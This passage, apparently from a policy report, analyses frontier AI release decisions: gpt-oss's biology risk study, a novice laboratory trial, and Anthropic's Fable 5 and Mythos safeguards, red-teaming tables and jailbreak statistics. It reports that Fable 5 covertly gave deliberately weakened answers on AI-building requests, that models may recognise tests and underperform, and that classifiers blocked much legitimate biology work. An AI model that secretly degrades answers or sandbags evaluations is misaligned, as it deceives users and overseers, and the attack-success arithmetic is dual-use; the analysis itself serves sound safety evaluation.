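This evidence was much more direct than what OpenAI had for GPT-2, because it concerned the model that would be released and what a determined attacker could turn it into. Its main weakness is its reliance on o3. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, pointed out that o3 had exceeded expert scores on three of four biology tests. The exception was a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, so the judgement that o3 was below High seemed to depend heavily on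 that test. gpt-oss-120b also scored below the experts on it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was less sure about both models. In a post about gpt-oss's biology results, he put the chance that it would in retrospect meet the biology threshold at perhaps 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. If o3 may have met the threshold, the fact that gpt-oss scored below o3 is only modest reassurance. Greenblatt guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, but he still thought it would save lives in the longer term. These are one person's rough estimates, but they show that someone can be unsure whether a model meets a threshold and still favour releasing it.

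Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons why they might have underestimated the model. Their training data was limited, they used fairly simple tools, and most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. The study also measured only what OpenAI could get the model to do in mid-2025, while the weights remain available as other people's methods improve. A developer can repeat the tests on a hosted model and tighten access if the results get worse, but it can't restrict weights it has already published, so its first estimate needs a margin for future discoveries.

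### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it replaced a flawed version of the laboratory-procedures test and reported more clearly how often the model had refused to answer.

OpenAI limited METR's review to recommendations that the company could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account of the review. It removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

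The scope also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, and developers who might make the model more dangerous without meaning to. METR gave the example of a biotechnology start-up that substantially retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result. A novice could then use a more capable model than the one OpenAI tested.

METR most importantly asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process", and later said that it had registered thresholds internally before the tests. It did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders could therefore help improve the tests, but they could not tell what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI had set no such limit for GPT-2 in 2019.

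### How each release raises the baseline

OpenAI's comparison with other open models is a marginal-risk argument, and there is a good case for it. If an equally dangerous model is already available for download, withholding another protects hardly anyone and deprives honest users of a useful model. Comparisons with existing models came up again in the dispute over the June 2026 export controls. The marginal-risk argument is weaker when several developers apply it in turn.

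Suppose that developers will publish any model that scores no more than $d$ points above the best one already available. If the best open model starts at $C_0$, then after $n$ releases the best available score can be as high as

$$C_n = C_0 + nd.$$

With $d = 4$, about the middle of SecureBio's range for gpt-oss, ten releases could add 40 points, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach high or critical levels of risk without any obvious jump. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

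The baseline for comparison changed even during OpenAI's own review. SecureBio had compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1 and found the strengthened model somewhat ahead. Two more Chinese open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out before OpenAI had finished. OpenAI tested them itself and cited the results as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could already do. The estimated marginal risk had fallen because other companies had released their models, while gpt-oss was as capable as before.

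The comparison was probably unfair to gpt-oss in one respect, because OpenAI did not strengthen the rival models in the same way. It may therefore have underestimated what attackers could already do and overstated how much gpt-oss would add. But two models with the same test score are not necessarily good substitutes, because scores miss some differences that matter to attackers. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to adapt or run, and how often it makes things up.

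The simplest remedy is to judge every release against an absolute limit or a fixed baseline. Gryphon had a similar problem with viruses, where modifications looked minor next to the 1918 flu strain. A fixed baseline keeps the total effect of many small steps visible. This remedy does not settle what a developer should do once someone else has published a model above the limit. The developer would then lose users by holding back, and might prevent little harm. A limit works much better if the leading open-weight developers all accept it, which they cannot do if a single company keeps it secret.

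### Open-weight releases in 2026

Some developers now do more than measure refusals. Thinking Machines Lab's worst-case tests of Inkling had the same purpose as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. DeepSeek assesses hosting and weight release separately, so it could offer a model as a service while it decides whether to release the weights. Both companies do this voluntarily and want to release the models they assess, and two examples do not show what the rest of the industry does.

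In 2025, OpenAI could say that gpt-oss was weaker than a closed model that was itself below the High threshold. That reassurance is also becoming harder to obtain. By July 2026, leading open systems were only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Wallace and colleagues had expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued. They suggested research on weights that resist being adapted to dangerous tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. Those defences need to exist before a developer publishes the weights, because publication can't be reversed.

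## What tests can show: a laboratory trial with novices, and red-teaming

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss measured how well a model answered questions and did tasks on a computer. Making a biological weapon also takes physical laboratory work, and a model can score well on written tests without helping much with that work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this help directly, the largest public trial of its kind.

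### The trial

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked independently in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial was a better measure of what the models could contribute than a test of the public versions would have been.

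Participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that does not cause disease and kept the tasks separate, so the tasks did not form a real production process. Each participant got objectives but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

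On the secondary measures, however, the AI group tended to do better. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended regularly (79.7% against 62.5%), but the researchers made several such comparisons and did not adjust for the greater chance of a false positive. AI users also finished the cell task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

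In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so even this result is consistent with AI providing no benefit.

The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed help choosing DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

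### Why "no significant difference" does not mean no uplift

When a result is not statistically significant, chance could easily explain the difference, but the true effect may still be large. The interval here ranges from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If two more AI users had finished, their group would have been ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%.

The interval is wide because so few people completed the core tasks. Statisticians usually calculate it on a logarithmic scale, where the variance of the ratio is approximately

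$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{77} + \frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{76} \approx 0.42.$$

Nearly all of that uncertainty arises because only nine of the 153 participants finished, 4 in one group and 5 in the other. With ten times as many participants and the same percentages, the interval would have been about 0.5 to 1.2.

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than anyone expected, and the researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial would therefore probably have missed an effect that nearly doubled the completion rate, from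 6.6% to about 12.3%.

The trial is still strong evidence against the idea that the best models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent virologists. About 95% of the people with unfiltered access to those models failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials.

How far the result supports lifting a restriction depends on who has the burden of proof. The trial does not show that a model is dangerous, and the upper end of the interval is too high to show that it is safe. A developer who must show safety could follow a method from drug trials by stating in advance the largest increase it considers tolerable and requiring the whole interval to fall below that limit. With a limit of 1.5, for example, this trial would have failed despite its reassuring headline result.

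### The models had changed before the results came out

The trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. For most of the trial, participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, almost ten months after the trial ended.

A finding of substantial uplift would have applied reasonably well to newer models, since they are seldom less capable, but a finding of little uplift does not, because newer models may no longer have the weaknesses that held people back. For example, better software can correct a wrong choice of DNA sequence. Hong and colleagues noted that specialised biology systems had already reduced such errors, and warned against using their results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk".

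Better models may help less with manual skills. People often argue that tacit knowledge, or skill learned by practice, will keep novices from making biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security. The trial partly supports them. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group learned it. But the DNA and virus tasks were harder than expected, so the barrier seems real for some kinds of work and weak for others.

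Laboratory trials will probably always lag behind the models, because recruiting people and letting them practise takes months. But tracking progress step by step, as this trial did, lets researchers see an effect before many people can finish the whole sequence.

### How Anthropic judged its newer models

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), the model "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, such as one developing a biological weapon. This is compatible with the trial, since Fable 5 is a much newer model and Anthropic was also concerned about sophisticated actors, including states with weapons programmes. The company based its conclusion on capability assessments, which are quicker than a laboratory trial but do not show whether anyone could finish the physical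 work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. In September, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, partly because it could not confidently rule this out, and judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had not reached the higher one.

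Much of the evidence on the higher threshold came from small groups of experts, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating in biology was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemistry experts, two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. Replacing one person on a panel that small could change the result.

In another exercise, teams of either specialist or generalist biologists, each working with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The judges could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario, which sounds close to replacing scarce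 specialists. The company still kept the model below the higher threshold because the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert was likely to catch.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with that conclusion but criticised how Anthropic reached it. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and Anthropic had not disclosed any third-party check of its biological and chemical risk assessment. On one automated test, the reviewers estimated that human participants received two to ten times as many resources as the model, which may have lowered the model's score. They expected this level of testing to be too shallow for more powerful models.

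A model may also behave differently during testing. Anthropic found that even a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In November, Anthropic decided that the next version, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the company's published tests. No expert team's plan had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Progress since Opus 5.5 therefore looks large in time saved but small in the feasibility of the plans.

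Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to say what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He expected that someone would eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, causing a sudden jump in capability, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". His doubt is reasonable because the company's judgement depends heavily on those weaknesses persisting. A new tool, or a second model that checks the first's work, might remove one of them between two rounds of testing.

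### What failed attacks prove

Anthropic said in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that government, private and internal teams had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic still thought someone would probably find one eventually.

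Those two statements are compatible, and a standard piece of statistics called the rule of three helps to explain why. Suppose that each attack has the same probability $p$ of succeeding and that attempts are independent, so the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The probability that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest success rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

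$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, all 300 attempts would fail about one time in twenty. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

Even that is too optimistic if the attempts resemble one another. Suppose the 300 attempts were really ten ideas, each reworded 30 times, and wording made no difference to whether an idea worked. The test would then contain ten independent results, and up to about 26% of such ideas could still work. Using several separate teams, as Anthropic did, helps because they are more likely to try different things.

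Skilled attackers violate the assumption of independence in another way, because they learn from each refusal and adjust the next attempt. They also share what they find, so once one person has a universal jailbreak, others can copy it. Their success rate may then be close to 100% until the developer fixes the flaw, which makes the average success rate of the earlier attempts almost irrelevant.

It may be more useful to ask how much skilled work it takes to find the first jailbreak. Suppose, again for illustration, that testers find nothing in 3,000 hours and that discoveries occur at a constant rate. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of one discovery per 1,000 hours. If outsiders spend 10,000 hours on the model after release, they could expect to find up to ten. A test that finds nothing therefore shows that people like the testers would need many hours to find a jailbreak, which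 is valuable to know, but far more people can look after a public release.

### Blocking 99% of attempts

Blocking harmful requests "in over 99% of cases", as claimed in the dispute over the June 2026 export controls, offers much less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has probability $p$ of getting through, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$.

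| Attempts | 99% blocked | 99.9% blocked | 99.99% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |

(Illustrative chances of at least one success, rounded.)

A developer can improve these odds by limiting attempts. If it closes an account after 20 blocked requests, an attacker facing a 99% block rate has about an 18% chance of getting an answer before that happens. With five accounts, the chance is back to 63%. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and combined its safeguards with monitoring meant to stop successful attacks quickly. A block rate is therefore weak evidence of security unless the developer also reports how quickly it notices repeated attempts and how easily a banned user can return.

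An attacker may need more than one leaked answer to cause harm, which favours the defender. If a project needed ten blocked answers and each attempt to get one succeeded 1% of the time, the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts on average, and a competent monitoring team should notice that many. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because every later request gets through.

The percentage also depends on which requests the developer tested. A classifier that blocks every request on 99 topics and none on the hundredth has a 99% block rate if each topic appears equally often in the test. An attacker interested in the hundredth topic would get past the classifier on the first attempt. Besides the average, reviewers need the results for each dangerous topic and for the best attacks on that topic.

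When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology blocks in August, it reported that the model now handed biology-related questions to a weaker one about 85% less often, a large improvement for legitimate users. It gave no figure for how often the new classifier would miss harmful and dual-use research requests, saying only that it would "still generally trigger" on them. If the classifier catches 99% of these requests, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and if it catches 99.99%, the chance is 1%.

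## Claude Mythos: from selected partners to general release

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without any government telling it to, and loosened the restriction in several steps over the next six months. It published detailed evidence for the first big step, the June release, and much less for the later ones.

### The April restriction

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a data leak revealed the model's existence in March. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Its programme for selected partners, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

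Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

Mythos Preview was also far better than earlier models at turning flaws into working attacks. In Anthropic's test on an old version of Firefox with some of its defences removed, Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the company's best public model in early June.

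Anthropic wanted defenders to get a head start before other developers caught up. Its condition for lifting the restrictions was better safeguards, which depended on evidence but was loosely defined. It planned to try new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model, a sensible precaution because a safeguard failure does less harm on a weaker model. Anthropic also said in the Mythos Preview system card, its published safety report on the model, that the findings would inform later releases.

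### One model with two sets of safeguards

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released a new Mythos-class model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing partners. The company was already adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to that group.

When a Fable 5 user asks about a blocked topic, the request usually goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. At launch, fallbacks applied to cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

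Falling back to Opus 4.8 is less frustrating than a refusal, and it also limits the risk, because a user whose request is caught by the classifier gets only the help that Opus 4.8 could already give. Anthropic concluded on this basis that Fable 5 provided no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, a conclusion that depends entirely on the classifier catching the request.

Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". No written threshold had determined when to release it. Anthropic's framework placed Mythos 5 in the lower of two tiers of cyber risk, and the company chose to add stronger safeguards anyway. Because it had restricted the model at its own discretion, it also had to judge for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

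### How the classifiers and the safety margin work

The cyber safeguard has two stages. A probe, a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity, screens every conversation. If it flags one, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained the system on examples of prohibited exchanges and on attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks, in which the model takes many steps by itself, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

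No classifier perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful. With a small margin, the classifier might miss 10 of them and block 1,000 harmless requests. A larger margin might reduce the misses to 1 but block 30,000 harmless requests. Because harmful requests are so rare, nearly everyone blocked under the larger margin is a legitimate user.

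The margin also makes some jailbreaks less serious. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but the answer lies within the margin and is very unlikely to help an attacker. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, far fewer than a universal jailbreak does.

Anthropic can reduce false positives in two ways. It can train a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which need not let more harmful requests through. Or it can shrink the margin, which makes the classifier more likely to miss harmful requests. Users see fewer blocks in both cases, so a fall in blocks is not a measure of how much extra risk the company has accepted.

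### The attacks on Fable 5's cyber safeguards

Anthropic published unusually specific results from its tests of the cyber safeguards.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions; some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable completion |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
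| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, and about five on another | One hard task and several simpler ones completed |
| 10a Labs, a contractor | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed |

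None of the testers found a universal jailbreak. The automated attacker had completed 57% of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards and 73% on Opus 4.7, so the new safeguards were a large improvement. Older models could complete the tasks most of the time, so when an attack failed, it was probably because the safeguards worked and not because the model lacked the ability.

According to Quartz (2026), the thousands of hours of red-teaming that Anthropic cited included work by the US government and the UK institute. The system card's chapter on these attacks describes about 1,000 hours of bounty work and some days or weeks of work by contractors, but no tests by the US government. Most of the bounty work was on Opus 4.8, with safeguards that were similar but, as Anthropic acknowledged, not identical to Fable 5's. Anthropic also acknowledged that participants could not automate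 their attacks or back up after a block, as a real attacker might.

The UK institute's result is probably the most informative, because its experts attacked the actual safeguards. They partly succeeded within hours and were still working when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that its methods needed a lot of adapting, so the time it took is not a fair way to compare the strength of these safeguards with others. Anthropic could still have waited for the final result. Because it didn't, it could only fix whatever the institute found later after the model was already released.

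The company said it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and that it would quickly update them if someone then published a universal jailbreak. This is the closest thing to a pass mark in the launch documents, though a fairly modest one, since it relies on delaying attackers and fixing holes quickly. On the interim evidence, the safeguards met it for long tasks but not for single questions.

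Anthropic also measured how often the classifiers caught undisguised attacks. In one test of Fable 5's ability to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. On average, they intervened after 27 turns.

### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but in June it was no longer sure that this was enough. It judged that Mythos 5 did not reach its higher threshold, which covers help with novel weapons, though it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

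The crop-disease exercise, which Anthropic had also run with Mythos 5, gave the strongest reason for concern. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. With only six teams, the result could be partly due to chance. But if access to the model can make up for missing expertise in a defensive project, it might do the same for an attacker.

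Sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a classifier that detects only obvious weapons questions would not stop them. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 until it could tell which ones were dangerous. Anthropic later said the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months longer.

This was a reasonable way to release a general-purpose model while the risks in one field, biology, remained unresolved. Programmers and lawyers did not have to wait for a better biology classifier, but biologists had to accept a restriction far wider than the danger justified. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

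The overall figure of 5% doesn't show how unevenly the restriction fell. If 2% of all sessions concerned biology and every one triggered a fallback, Fable 5 would be almost useless to biologists, but the overall rate could still be well under 5%.

### The August change and its missing evidence

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data.

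Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms, teach biology and help health professionals with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% fall in biology fallbacks measures the benefit of the change but not its risk, which depends on how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic gave no figure for these misses, and its announcement does not compare them with the old classifier's or report results from attacks on the new one. Anthropic had published attack results for the cyber safeguards two months earlier.

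Publishing a false-negative rate should not have been especially hard. Anthropic could have run both classifiers on the same requests and asked biologists to read a random sample of the requests that only the old classifier blocked. If they read 3,000 and found none that were harmful, the rule of three would put the harmful share below about 0.1%. Real attackers are rare in ordinary traffic, so red-teamers would also have to attack the new classifier directly. Anthropic may have done both and kept the results private, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. But a single false-negative rate for each broad topic would tell the public a good deal without helping attackers much.

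The content of the change is reassuring, because explaining a blood test is very different from designing a virus, and the topics that most worried Anthropic stayed blocked. Anthropic also sorted the topics quickly. A year after suspending gain-of-function projects in 2025, NIH had still not finished sorting them. Anthropic unblocked the most clearly harmless biology topics within two months, even though government export controls took the model offline for nearly three weeks of that time.

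### Fable 5.1: finding flaws but not exploiting them

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and relaxed the cyber safeguards. Users could now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, which defenders must find before they can fix them. Requests to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), do penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its security), or scan compiled programs for flaws still triggered a fallback.

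The distinction is useful but imprecise, because an attacker also has to find a flaw first. Anthropic itself classed vulnerability-finding as ambiguous in June and blocked it. That month, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some vulnerabilities despite the safeguards, and their report prompted the export controls. Anthropic investigated and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

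This marginal-risk argument supports allowing at least the easier kinds of search, but it is weaker for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* justifies the change by the value of defensive work and does not estimate how much the new permission would help attackers. A list of flaws may greatly help a skilled attacker, though it is of little use to someone who cannot write an exploit.

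Anthropic reported that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, would see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. It described this as a reduction in false positives, but acknowledged that part of it came from allowing vulnerability-finding, which the old rules restricted. That part isn't evidence that the classifier became more accurate. Anthropic had also made the cyber classifier stricter in June, which caused more false alarms in routine coding, and the September comparison was with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If that means the stricter version, part of the improvement only reversed the June change.

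Two outside organisations tested the new cyber safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. In June it had said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The two claims are hard to compare, because severity on Anthropic's proposed scale also depends on how easily attackers could find and use a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak that only a few experts could find might therefore be rated below critical.

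At the same time, Anthropic weakened another safeguard for some customers. Business customers had objected to the rule that Anthropic must keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days. Anthropic designed a replacement that keeps the data on the customer's own systems, to be introduced in phases from the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible companies could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. These are established businesses and probably a low risk, but Anthropic waived the old safeguard before the new one was in place and gave customer feedback as the reason.

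### Trusted access for defenders and scientists

Anthropic built the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists with the US government. Approved professionals can use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development, while the other safeguards, including those on hacking, stay in place.

In June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would be able to join the programme in the coming weeks. On August 27, eleven weeks after the launch, it reported that it had enrolled the first participants. Other researchers in biology and chemistry were limited to Opus models until the programme expanded.

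In October, Anthropic opened three tiers to security professionals as part of its expanded Cyber Verification Program. Each tier includes Mythos 5.1 and later models. Existing Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access tier. Applicants choose the tier that suits their work, which is an improvement on Glasswing, where Anthropic mostly picked the partners.

Anthropic also offers some of the model's abilities without giving customers direct access to it. Its Claude Security product, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review, has run on Mythos models since September. Customers get help with a specific defensive task and have much less freedom to redirect the model towards an attack. This would suit small companies that could not pass a demanding security review.

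OpenAI runs a similar scheme for biologists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

The unrestricted model was still not generally available by November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers it only to vetted organisations through the two verification programmes. Strictly speaking, Anthropic has never lifted the April restriction on Mythos-level hacking, but it has released the model's other abilities and gradually reduced what it blocks.

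### Does starting broad and narrowing work?

The main advantage of starting with a broad block is that early mistakes mostly inconvenience people and Anthropic can correct them, so a researcher who gets a weaker answer in June can get a better one in August. If the company had started with a narrow block and missed something dangerous, it could have tightened the classifier afterwards, but the user would already have had the answer.

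Anthropic gets more evidence of false positives than of misses, where a harmful answer gets through. Users who get a fallback see a notice and complain, so Anthropic hears about false positives every day, while someone who gets a harmful answer keeps quiet. Over several rounds of adjustment, a company that responds mainly to feedback will tend to loosen its safeguards even if the risk has not changed. Bug bounties and monitoring provide some evidence of misses, and since July researchers have also had a channel for submitting cyber jailbreaks to Anthropic. But the published justifications still focus heavily on false positives, citing 85% and 60% reductions in blocks and no corresponding figure for misses.

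A company could counter this tendency by setting a maximum miss rate before each change and publishing the result afterwards. It could also introduce the change for a small share of users first and compare them with the rest.

### Objections from users and researchers

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions, including those about biological and chemical research. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Penn replied that the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first and wanted to make the model available as soon as it safely could. The August and September changes partly addressed this problem, but not for professional biologists.

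A hidden safeguard caused the most anger. Without telling users, Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building advanced AI systems (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up competitors that might release powerful models without adequate safeguards, and it expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within about a day of the launch, it apologised and said it would make the limit visible. The system card now describes an ordinary fallback.

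The reversal was right even if one accepts the restriction's purpose. A hidden restriction leaves users unsure whether a poor answer reflects the model's full ability. It also prevents them from reporting false positives, and Anthropic needs those reports to narrow a broad safeguard.

Others complained that access was unequal. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a research group, pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while obstructing everyone else, which could increase its lead. The same concern applies to biology. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of its own experts' drug-design work about tenfold. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* later reported results obtained partly with Mythos models and acknowledged that life-science research was still blocked in the company's most capable model. In September, Mythos 5.1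 was available only to a set of US organisations.

Anthropic could reply that it can supervise its own scientists more closely than outside ones, and that its results helped show what the model could do. Both points are fair, and the company has been widening access. These arguments justify a head start, but they do not determine how long it should be. A public deadline for considering outside applicants would at least keep administrative delays from increasing the company's advantage.

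The objection that Anthropic is judging its own case is harder to answer, because the company has a financial interest in how strict its restrictions are. Nolan notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing for a stock-market listing. The planned listing gave it a strong commercial reason to want the safeguards to be ready, though the timing does not show that it compromised on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, saw the opposite problem in the hidden limits, which he thought strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

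Anthropic's best defence is that it lets outsiders test its safeguards and publishes unflattering results, including the UK institute's partial success. It also reports that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the cyber safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic was more open than OpenAI was in deciding to publish gpt-oss. But under Anthropic's process, none of these testers could delay the release, and the company named no outside tester for the August biology change. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could also review the evidence before a safeguard is relaxed.

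### The incidents of July to September

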